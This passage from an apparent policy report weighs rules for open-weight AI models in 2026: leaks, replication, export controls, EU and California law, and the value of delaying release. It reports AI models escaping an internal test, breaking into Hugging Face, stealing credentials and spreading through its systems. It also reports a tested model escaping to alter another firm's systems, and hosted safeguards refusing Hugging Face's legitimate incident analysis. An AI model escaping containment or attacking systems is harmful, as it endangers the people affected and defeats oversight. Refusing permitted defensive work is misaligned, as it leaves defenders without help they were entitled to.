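Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. Its 12% success rate at attacking known browser flaws comes from Anthropic's test, not ExploitBench, so it doesn't show exactly how much better GLM-5.3 is than K3. But it suggests that some ability to write complete browser exploits reached open-weight models within about four months of Mythos Preview. In April, Anthropic had guessed that other companies would need 6 to 12 months to build similar models. GLM-5.3 is less reliable than Mythos Preview, but it arrived early enough to make that guess look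 optimistic. Maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw, so a four-month lag leaves them only about a month to spare.

American developers publish large models too. By mid-July, the American company Thinking Machines Lab had released the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters (Dubach, 2026, *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*). By October, *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* had compared K3 with GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-27B, using DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash to help judge the threat reports. Closed models had advanced as well, and in late September AISI published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AISI had promised to measure K3's lag in the same way as GLM-5.2's once the weights were released, but its list of publications up to 26 October included no such result.

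## Proposed and adopted rules for open-weight models, 2024 to 2026

American officials had been debating whether to restrict open-weight models for almost three years when Moonshot AI published Kimi K3. In that time, the European Union and California had passed laws that apply to some of these models. Rules can target developers that publish their weights, outsiders who build an equivalent model, or people who might leak a model's weights, but few do much about all three.

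### The NTIA's advice to monitor, 2024

President Biden requested a study of open-weight models in his October 2023 executive order on AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024. It advised the government to monitor these models but not to restrict them for now. The agency weighed the marginal risks and benefits of publication and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

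NTIA had considered tougher options, such as requiring staged release or having an agency approve licences before a developer published weights. It also set out the argument that restricting models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to design and produce. It proposed instead that the government collect evidence, including on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and step in if the risks crossed certain thresholds.

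That was reasonable advice in 2024, but it depended on somebody setting the thresholds. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and K3 are much like the monitoring the NTIA had in mind, yet the government has never published a level of ability at which it would act against an open-weight model.

### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary review with developers. It was to work as follows:

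1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
2. If it counts, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
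3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order resembles Project Glasswing but also involves the government. Developers give officials access to the model, though not necessarily a copy of the weights, and the order calls for protections against leaks and misuse by insiders while officials have access. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or publishing a model. It considers only cyber security, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing biological viruses would not qualify for review.

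The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also said that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models would be a new target for attackers.

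Agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the White House did not plan to publish it, and that the text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still not public and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

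American developers have a strong reason to volunteer, since they saw what Commerce did to Fable 5. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter that OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Chinese developers have much less reason to cooperate. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

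### Should open models be exempt?

The exemption matters more if it applies before a developer publishes a model's weights. Once the weights are out, nobody can recall them, so the government loses little by agreeing not to restrict the model. But Axios describes companies submitting closed models and the administration leaving open ones outside the framework. On that reading, a developer that intends to publish a model can skip the review, which is the last point at which a bad result could make a difference. Early testing is more valuable for an open model than for a hosted one, because a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous can be switched off.

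Supporters of the exemption worry most about competition. Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) argues that limits on American open models would favour Chinese ones. A start-up that had to wait for officials before publishing could lose its users to a Chinese company that didn't. Supporters would also rather regulate whoever still controls the model. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes regulating the firms that provide access to models instead of open weights, because those firms can see requests and close accounts.

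The exemption may also help Chinese developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same, and that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Exempting all open models protects American publishers against Chinese ones, but also gives Chinese publishers an advantage over closed American companies.

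MacCarthy (2026) makes the fullest case against exempting open-weight models, in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake let Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet, where it altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy saw no sense in testing version 1.1 but exempting 1.2 merely because Meta had made a different business decision about its weights.

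Reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is the better answer to the usual objection that testing an open model is pointless because anyone can strip out its safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation. That reply is weak because a host can refuse to fine-tune a model for a suspicious customer.

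MacCarthy also wants the government to ban models that fail. A ban would not stop everyone, but neither do laws against guns or copyright infringement. MacCarthy argues that an attacker would have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and that American law can reach both. But the leaked LLaMA spread by torrent, without any such platform. The argument about servers is stronger for a model as large as K3, though enforcing a ban on servers abroad would still require other countries' help. MacCarthy hoped that talks between the United States and China due to start in September could provide some of that help.

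### The dispute over Chinese models in the summer of 2026

K3's release in July revived an argument inside the administration over measures against Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that officials had considered several such measures in 2025, but colleagues who feared stifling innovation had blocked them all. Some of those colleagues had since left. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarising *New York Times* reporting, describes the options senior officials discussed after K3 appeared.

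| Option | What it would do | What it would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence to supply American technology to a listed developer | Weights already online |
| Sanctions | Punish developers and cut them off from American business | Copies already downloaded |
| Ban on cloud deals | Stop American cloud companies from doing business with the developers | Hosts abroad and private copies |
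| Liability for hosts | Allow hosting only by companies that guarantee security and pay for breaches | Hosts abroad and private copies |
| Procurement rules | Keep the models out of government work | Everyone else |
| Official warning | Discourage companies from using the models | Anyone who ignores it |

An Entity List entry does not seem to cut off American access to a company's open-weight models, although Axios describes it as effectively doing so without a licence. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025, and Americans have continued to download its models. The list mainly controls what companies may send to a listed firm, and people who download a free file send the firm nothing of value.

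None of these measures would have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3 in Beijing, but they would have affected who in the United States could conveniently use it. This might protect American users from a hidden flaw in the model and make it less profitable to distil American models, but it would hardly affect foreign criminals.

#### The industry letter

On 24 July Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a version of the letter with more than 200 signatories, including Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Mistral and Hugging Face. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models cheaply, keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier. They admit that developers cannot control weights after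 release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that wider access lets more people find and fix weaknesses.

Most signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and wants customers other than the few large laboratories that are starting to design their own chips. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, mentions Replit, which sells services built on other developers' models and would welcome cheaper ones. OpenAI sells closed models, so it seems to have less to gain, but Forlini suggests that it may fear a government that decides which models companies can offer. The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence about safety, though they may still be right.

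#### Anthropic's position

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on the company's website on 27 July, writing that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calling those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because the people likely to attack hospitals or make weapons are not legitimate American businesses.

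Amodei also called for the United States to keep powerful chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to agree. He thought agreement might be possible on biological weapons, which threaten China as well.

Amodei disagreed with the signatories' assumption that spreading a capability helps defenders at least as much as attackers. He warned that a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. This is a good reason not to apply conclusions about software to biology, since a software defender can sometimes patch a flaw within days.

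The *New York Times*, as summarised by The Decoder, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This is compatible with Amodei's denial, because action against distillation would restrict rivals without banning open weights. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restrictions. It sells access to closed models, says that Chinese developers have copied their abilities, and would face less competition if mandatory tests delayed others' releases. But Anthropic would also have to test its own models, and its argument about who misuses models counts against a ban on open weights, which would have helped it most.

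#### The attack on Hugging Face

The letter's supporters had a recent example. In July an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. To work out what the agent had done, the company needed an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried hosted models, but according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, which the safeguards could not distinguish from an attack in progress. Fortune (2026) reports that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

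Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines. The company finished the work in hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. It advised others to have such a model ready before they need one, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

The incident shows that refusals can hinder defenders during an emergency. It is weaker evidence that defenders need published weights, because a hosted model with fewer restrictions, such as the Mythos 5 that Glasswing members use, might have done the analysis. But Hugging Face would have needed approval in advance and would have had to send live credentials to another company during the break-in.

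Opponents of open release can't easily blame the attack on open weights either, because OpenAI later disclosed that its closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried it out after escaping an internal test.

The administration set aside the tougher options and turned to making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's planned visit in September. That month, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

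### The House report of November

On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They found that this use was already widespread and hard to track. They attributed the models' popularity to low prices, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and conceded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could compete at the price buyers want.

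Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen cited Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as having used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. The chairmen recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want to build up American open models, find out which models organisations are running, and penalise developers that distil American models illicitly.

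The chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and then had to remove at great public expense. The comparison is only partly convincing. A company can replace a model on its servers much more easily than a carrier can replace equipment on thousands of towers, although it loses its work on fine-tuning and testing. A downloaded model also has no built-in connection to its developer. It could still contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss, such as writing subtly insecure code in certain circumstances, and the chairmen are right that this matters more as companies give models more to do.

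Their proposals address dependence on China and the security of American users, but would do little about criminals who download the same weights. The NTIA had studied whether publication itself is too dangerous. By late November, the main American proposals on open models had shifted to whose open models Americans should use.

### Where export controls can still act

Posting weights requires no export licence, but export controls can still apply at the chokepoints Khawam has in mind. A few possible chokepoints occur at different stages of a model's lifecycle.

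A government can restrict the sale of advanced chips before a model is trained. Export controls slow replication mainly this way, because a developer without enough computing power can't train an equivalent model, however much it has learned from papers and leaks. Amodei considers chips the most effective point for holding China back. Schiffer replies that export controls buy time but can no longer determine who leads. Moonshot built K3 while such controls were in place, which supports Schiffer. But Project Glasswing needed only time, and even a few months' delay would have let maintainers repair more software.

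While a trained model's weights are still secret, a government can require a licence to send them abroad. Such a rule covers a developer that wants to give a foreign customer a copy, much as Mistral gave one to the customer whose employee leaked it. It does little to stop theft, but it can make thieves easier to prosecute.

Once a model is published, a government can control only the machines that run it. It therefore has some control over a model as large as K3, at least within its own territory, but none over one that runs on a laptop.

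The country where a developer is based can also stop publication. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. The Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot or Z.ai from posting their weights far more directly than the US government could. It would have commercial and strategic reasons to do so if the models became valuable enough to keep, whatever it thought about misuse.

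### Whether publishing weights is speech

An American law that required a licence to publish weights would also face difficulty under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people ask officials for permission before they speak. In the 1990s, programmers challenged export licences for encryption software on this ground, and some appeals judges agreed that source code is protected speech.

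Weights are harder to classify. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes them from source code, which programmers write partly to explain ideas to one another. Weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, and nobody can read an opinion in them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a limit on sharing dangerous weights would target what the weights do, and that courts have upheld such limits even for source code.

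Another essay in Lawfare presents the opposite view of language models, which is that they have a claim to count as speech in their own right because developers make them from human writing to produce more writing. A court that accepted this argument would demand a very strong justification for any restriction. The argument seems less persuasive for a model's ability to write exploits than for its ability to write essays, but the same file contains both abilities, so a ban on publishing it would restrict both.

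Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that legislators should include First Amendment protections in any licensing scheme, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The censor had to decide quickly and, to block a film, had to go to court, prove that the film was unprotected, and get a prompt ruling from a judge.

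For model weights, this might mean a fixed deadline for the government's review, a public standard for what counts as dangerous, and a judge's decision before any lasting ban. A court would need a way to examine classified tests, and a rival could publish something similar before the court ruled. The June order on Fable 5 had none of these protections. Executive Order 14409 avoids most of the problem by disclaiming any power to license, though a developer might still argue that a threat of export controls makes a voluntary review compulsory.

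### The EU AI Act

The European Union has gone further than the United States by imposing binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. These rules, part of the AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules took effect. The rules cover developers anywhere in the world who offer a model in the EU, including by posting its weights on a public site.

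The EU AI Act gives open models a limited exemption. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the model's weights and information about its design and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must give to regulators and to companies building on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

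Not every open-weight model qualifies. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use, limit the number of users or require separate commercial agreements for certain uses. Llama's licence is excluded because it sets a limit of 700 million monthly users. K3's licence is probably excluded too, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

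A model also loses the exemption if it poses *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds this threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of text, so K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the much smaller K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3 very probably exceeds the threshold too.

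The EU therefore regulates what a developer does before publication. A developer may publish a systemic-risk model if it shows that the risks are acceptable, but with open weights it can't count on monitoring to reduce them to that level. The rules cover replication only by giving a replicator that offers its own model in the EU the same duties as the original developer.

The duty to secure weights addresses leaks. A voluntary code of practice spells out the details, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply. Signatories must protect a model from theft and unauthorised release until they publish its weights or securely delete them. They don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so, as with Biden's diffusion rule, each stronger open-weight release reduces the range of models they must protect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and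 Mistral signed the code, but Meta refused.

The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall an open-weight model, but this would remove the official copy and leave the others in circulation. The Act also does little about people who strip out safeguards. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using about a third as much computing power as the original training, and removing safeguards by abliteration takes almost none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that existing regulations can't contain the systemic risks of modified open models.

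### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and has no exemption for open weights. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

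SB 53 lets a developer publish any weights, provided it discloses how it has dealt with the risks and follows its own framework. By the same rule of thumb, K3 would have come under the law only if it had been trained on about 160 trillion tokens, far more than Moonshot is likely to have used. The threshold applies to the developers that use the most compute, so a follower that gets close to the frontier with less, through better methods or distillation, can stay below it.

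The framework must describe how the developer protects *unreleased* weights from being altered or taken. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovered that an intruder had copied its best model would not have to report the theft on that ground until somebody was hurt, when the warning would be much less useful.

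The law may not last in its present form. Pillsbury mentions a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws.

### Which routes the rules cover

Governments can most easily impose duties on developers within their jurisdiction. The rules on leaks do this fairly well because the developer still holds the weights. Replication is much harder to cover because the replicator may be in another country, train a model that falls below a legal threshold, or not volunteer for review.

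| Rule or proposal | Status, December 2026 | Deliberate publication | Replication | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA advice (2024) | Advice only | Monitor, don't restrict | Track how fast open models catch up | Not a main concern |
| Executive Order 14409 | Adopted, with an unpublished voluntary framework | Reportedly no restriction after release | Covers only developers that volunteer | Protections while officials have access |
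| Measures against Chinese models | Considered in 2025 and 2026, then set aside | Limits on American hosting and use | Sanctions might deter distillation | None |
| House chairmen's proposals | Recommended in November 2026 | Limits on use in federal and sensitive work | Penalties for illicit distillation | Sharing of information about threats |
| Chip export controls | In force | None | Slow it down | Make large stolen models harder to run |
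| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Testing and risk reduction for systemic-risk models | Same duties for a replicator that offers its model in the EU | Duty to secure systemic-risk models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Disclosure, with no ban | Covers only models above 10^26 operations | Disclosure of security measures, limited incident reports |

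## What the cases share, where they differ and what follows for release rules

A rule about who may use a model matters only while someone controls the model. In the cases from GPT-2 to Kimi K3, that control lasted from less than a day to more than two years.

| Model | What the developer or government restricted | Route that opened | How long control lasted | Who gained the model or an equivalent | Could anyone withdraw it? |
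|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | The full model's weights | Replication | 6 months | Anyone | No |
| GPT-3 (2020) | The weights | Replication | 26 months, until BLOOM matched its size | Anyone with enough hardware | Not the replica |
| NovelAI's image models (2022) | The weights | Weight leak | 3 days after launch | Anyone | No |
| LLaMA (2023) | Downloads, for approved researchers only | Weight leak | About a week | Anyone | No |
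| Miqu (2024) | A copy for an early customer | Weight leak | About 4 months after training | Anyone | No |
| gpt-oss (2025) | The weights, during testing | Deliberate publication | Until OpenAI chose to publish | Anyone | No |
| Mythos Preview (2026) | Hosted access, for about 50 organisations | Access leak | Less than a day | A handful of forum members | Yes, but not its past answers |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | Hosted access by foreign nationals | None known | 18 days, until the government lifted its order | Nobody new | Yes, within hours |
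| Kimi K3 (2026) | The weights | Deliberate publication | 11 days | Anyone with enough hardware | No |

Only the providers of hosted models could still shut people out after outsiders had got in.

How long a developer kept control of a model depended mostly on how many people had a copy and how hard the model was to rebuild. Meta sent LLaMA's weights to outside researchers, and they leaked within a week. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights to the public, and few groups could afford to train a model that large.

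These models are a poor sample for judging how often control fails, because successful control attracts little attention. Few people remember DeepMind's Gopher, for example, which the company never released.

### The same model, an equal model or a weaker one

People who say that a restricted model "is out" may mean any of three things, and release rules fail differently in each case: the model itself has leaked, somebody has released an equally capable one, or an available weaker model is enough to cause the harm in question.

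LLaMA's own weights leaked, which made vetting, monitoring and recall ineffective all at once. Only rules that apply before a leak, such as security duties or a limit on the number of copies, could have helped. The developer at least knows exactly what attackers have, because it can test its own copy.

When another developer releases an equally capable model, the original rule still works as written but restricts much less. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview. By July, according to UK AISI and CAISI, four publicly released closed models had completed the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. Project Glasswing therefore had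 less to protect than Anthropic had expected.

But those rivals were hosted models, so their providers could still refuse requests and close accounts. Another hosted model of equal capability gives attackers one more provider to try, and they will try the laxest. If the equally capable model has open weights, no provider can block access to it. Equivalence also depends on the task: K3 was a fair substitute for Fable 5 in programming but a poor one in writing exploits.

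A weaker model can be enough for people with modest aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and each attempt cost about $72. If that rate held, an attacker would pay about $720 per success. One success in a simulation without defenders is weak evidence for any rate, but a criminal who will settle for any weakly defended company can tolerate many failures.

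Rules that apply only to the most advanced models don't cover this kind of harm. Kembery warns of small models that have dangerous abilities but need too little computing power to reach a legal threshold. A rule meant to prevent a particular harm has to be based on how much ability that harm requires, however far ahead the best models are.

### The chance that at least one route opens

Suppose that in a given year a model has a 10% chance of leaking and a 20% chance that an outside group will replicate it and publish the result. There is also a 50% chance that a rival will publish a comparable model of its own. These numbers are invented. If the three events are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, so the chance that at least one happens is 64%. In general:

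P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − replication) × (1 − rival)

| Situation | Leak | Replication | Rival publishes | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 10% | 20% | 50% | 64% |
| Close race, perfect security | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Close race, rival's chance halved | 10% | 20% | 25% | 46% |
| Developer far ahead | 10% | 5% | 5% | 19% |
| Far ahead, much better security | 1% | 5% | 5% | 11% |
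| Far ahead, rival's chance halved | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 17% |

Perfect security achieves little in a close race because preventing a leak helps only in years when nobody publishes an equivalent. That is 40% of years, so eliminating a 10% chance of a leak lowers the overall annual risk by 4 percentage points. When a developer is far ahead, nobody publishes an equivalent in 90% of years, so cutting the chance of a leak from 10% to 1% lowers the risk by about 8 points. Security therefore improves public safety most when the developer has a long lead. Even then, a 19% annual chance that at least one route opens grows to about 47% over three years.

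In practice, the routes are not independent. Cheaper computing helps both replicators and rivals, and an impressive model attracts both thieves and imitators. If leaks and replications happened only in years when a rival also published, the 64% in the close race would fall to 50%. Perfect security would then make no difference, because the rival would have made the model's abilities public anyway.

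Other links between the routes raise the figure. The Brown students published OpenGPT-2 partly because OpenAI was withholding the original, and once an equal model is public, few people will bother to steal or rebuild one. If no two routes ever opened in the same year, the chance of at least one opening that year would be the sum of 10%, 20% and 50%, or 80%.

Shared causes seem the stronger influence, so the true chance in such a race is probably somewhat below 64%. But one opening can also make later ones more likely. According to Fortune, the forum group that reached Mythos Preview guessed where to find it partly from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from the training company Mercor. Mistral used Llama 2's published weights to build the model that later leaked as Miqu. A calculation for one model in one year leaves out how a leak of that model can help people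 get the next one.

### Whether control is futile

Anyone who calls control futile is claiming that controlled models or their equivalents become available, that this happens before the delay does any good, and that they reach the people the rule was meant to stop.

The claim that models get out is the best supported. The open letter published by Microsoft adds that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. This is a good reason to distrust a developer who promises perfect control, but it is weaker evidence that control always fails, because an intruder who gets into a hosted service usually gains an account and not the weights. Nobody has publicly confirmed that GPT-3's weights leaked.

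The cases differ greatly in whether controlled release delayed public access for long enough to be useful. LLaMA leaked after a week, which was too soon for the delay to be of any use, and OpenAI kept withholding GPT-2 for ten weeks after an equivalent model was public. GPT-3 had no public equivalent for two years, which was long enough for almost any purpose. K3, published almost four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, still could not turn a browser flaw into a working attack.

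People often make the last claim without distinguishing between kinds of attacker. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that a state like China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may rely more heavily on open ones. So even if China could have got into Mythos Preview, Anthropic may still have kept it from a ransomware gang, which no developer can do once a model's weights are public.

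Control is close to futile for gated downloads with many recipients and for models that a couple of students can rebuild, but it can still work for a hosted model that does something no published model can do. Whether control is worthwhile is a separate question, and Casper and colleagues say it remains unclear how much more risk open-weight models pose than closed ones.

### What a delay is worth

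Delaying a model's release is valuable if no equivalent model is available for some period, if defenders have something useful to do in that period, and if they do it fast enough. Software security has the best data on how fast defenders act.

Suppose 1,000 computers run a program with a serious flaw, a restricted model has found it, and a patch is ready on the day the restriction begins. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives figures from more than a billion repair records held by the security company Qualys. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open four weeks after the US government listed a flaw as being used by attackers, and about 9% looked unlikely ever to be closed. Assume owners keep patching at the same proportional pace until only those 9% remain.

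| Head start before attackers get an equivalent model | Computers still open to attack | Closed in the last four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | |
| 4 weeks | 350 | 650 |
| 8 weeks | 164 | 186 |
| 12 weeks | 111 | 53 |
| 16 weeks | 96 | 15 |

The first month is worth more than forty times as much as the fourth. But owners can't install a patch until somebody writes it. If the maintainers need 12 weeks, a 12-week head start leaves all 1,000 computers open, and a 16-week head start leaves 350 open. An extra month of control can therefore be nearly worthless or the most valuable of all, depending on when the patch arrives.

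The pace in the example is also rather optimistic, because owners have more reason to hurry over flaws that attackers already use than over flaws a model has just found. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch even a flaw in active use. They fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the government's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

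In open-source software, writing patches has been a bigger obstacle than installing them. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has reported to maintainers. A copy of its figures preserved by Openwall (2026) shows that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws by 22 May. By 2 November they had patched 629 of 5,087. Between those dates, maintainers finished about 23 patches a week, while Anthropic and the security firms it hired reported more than six new flaws for every patch. If only 12% of flaws are patched in time, even allowing 16 weeks for installation would close only about 11% of the openings.

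In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average can include only flaws that had already been patched, so it excludes the large majority, which were still unpatched.

Patrick Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, doubts the dashboard's figures. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the dashboard listed 421. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. If Claude exaggerates how serious flaws are, the backlog is less dangerous than it looks, but the head start has also given people less protection.

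Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. But Anthropic restricted the model largely because of how well it wrote exploits, so there would still be a case for the restriction even if the denial were correct.

What companies achieved with a weaker model that was already on sale complicates the case for Glasswing. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. As Anthropic points out, the comparison isn't quite fair, because companies were fixing their own code and most open-source maintainers are volunteers. The companies' flaws may also have been less serious. Still, the comparison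 suggests that a shortage of people to write patches was a bigger obstacle than limited access to the best model, and that paying maintainers might do more good than restricting the model for another month.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects defence in biology to take years, so a lead of four to six months would barely be enough to start the work. Restrictions in this field are therefore worth having mainly if they last for years, which is much harder to arrange once several developers have similar models.

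Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from the summer of 2026, instead argues that a six-month lag gives people with closed models enough time to prepare for an open model that might act against human interests. For misuse by criminals, it advises waiting until the first small disaster to seek a ban, since a political fight now would be hopeless. It reasons that governments react strongly to such disasters, and that AI will probably make attacks slightly worse before it makes them catastrophic.

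This is a sensible view of the politics, but a ban after the first disaster can't recall the model that caused it. For hacking, that may be tolerable, since people can patch software afterwards. For biology, even by the post's own account, attacks are so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no small disaster to serve as a warning. That favours withholding the riskiest models until society is better able to cope, as Seger and colleagues advise.

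### Whether restriction pushes use out of sight

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting open-weight models may increase the danger. The argument runs as follows:

1. Most countries can't train a frontier model, and many organisations depend on open weights for AI they can run and adapt themselves.
2. If governments restrict those weights and offer nothing in their place, the demand remains.
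3. People turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips, and providers in countries with looser rules.
4. Use therefore moves from places where somebody can audit at least part of it to places where almost nobody can.

As evidence, Gomes cites an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cyber security leaders by the research company Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Both examples show that some people evade restrictions, but not how many others give up. The survey also concerns employers' bans on tools that anyone can open in a browser, and these bans are much easier to get around than a developer's decision to keep its weights private.

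The best reply is that withholding weights, unlike closing a monitored service, takes no supervision away. Suppose a provider's monitoring stops 60% of the misuse that malicious customers attempt. If the provider closes the service, misuse rises only if more than 40% of those customers find an unsupervised model that is just as useful to them. But nobody monitors people who run downloaded weights at home, so withholding the weights can't increase misuse by driving them elsewhere. And if the model does something that no other model can do, they have no equal substitute.

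The displacement argument is therefore much stronger against closing hosted services than against withholding dangerous weights. Anthropic's block on China sent customers to resellers, and the June order on Fable 5 made Chinese weights more attractive abroad. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought the industry's worry about limits on open models was reasonable given what happened to Fable 5.

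An American limit on harmless open models would mostly push people toward Chinese ones, which Schiffer reports already made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year.

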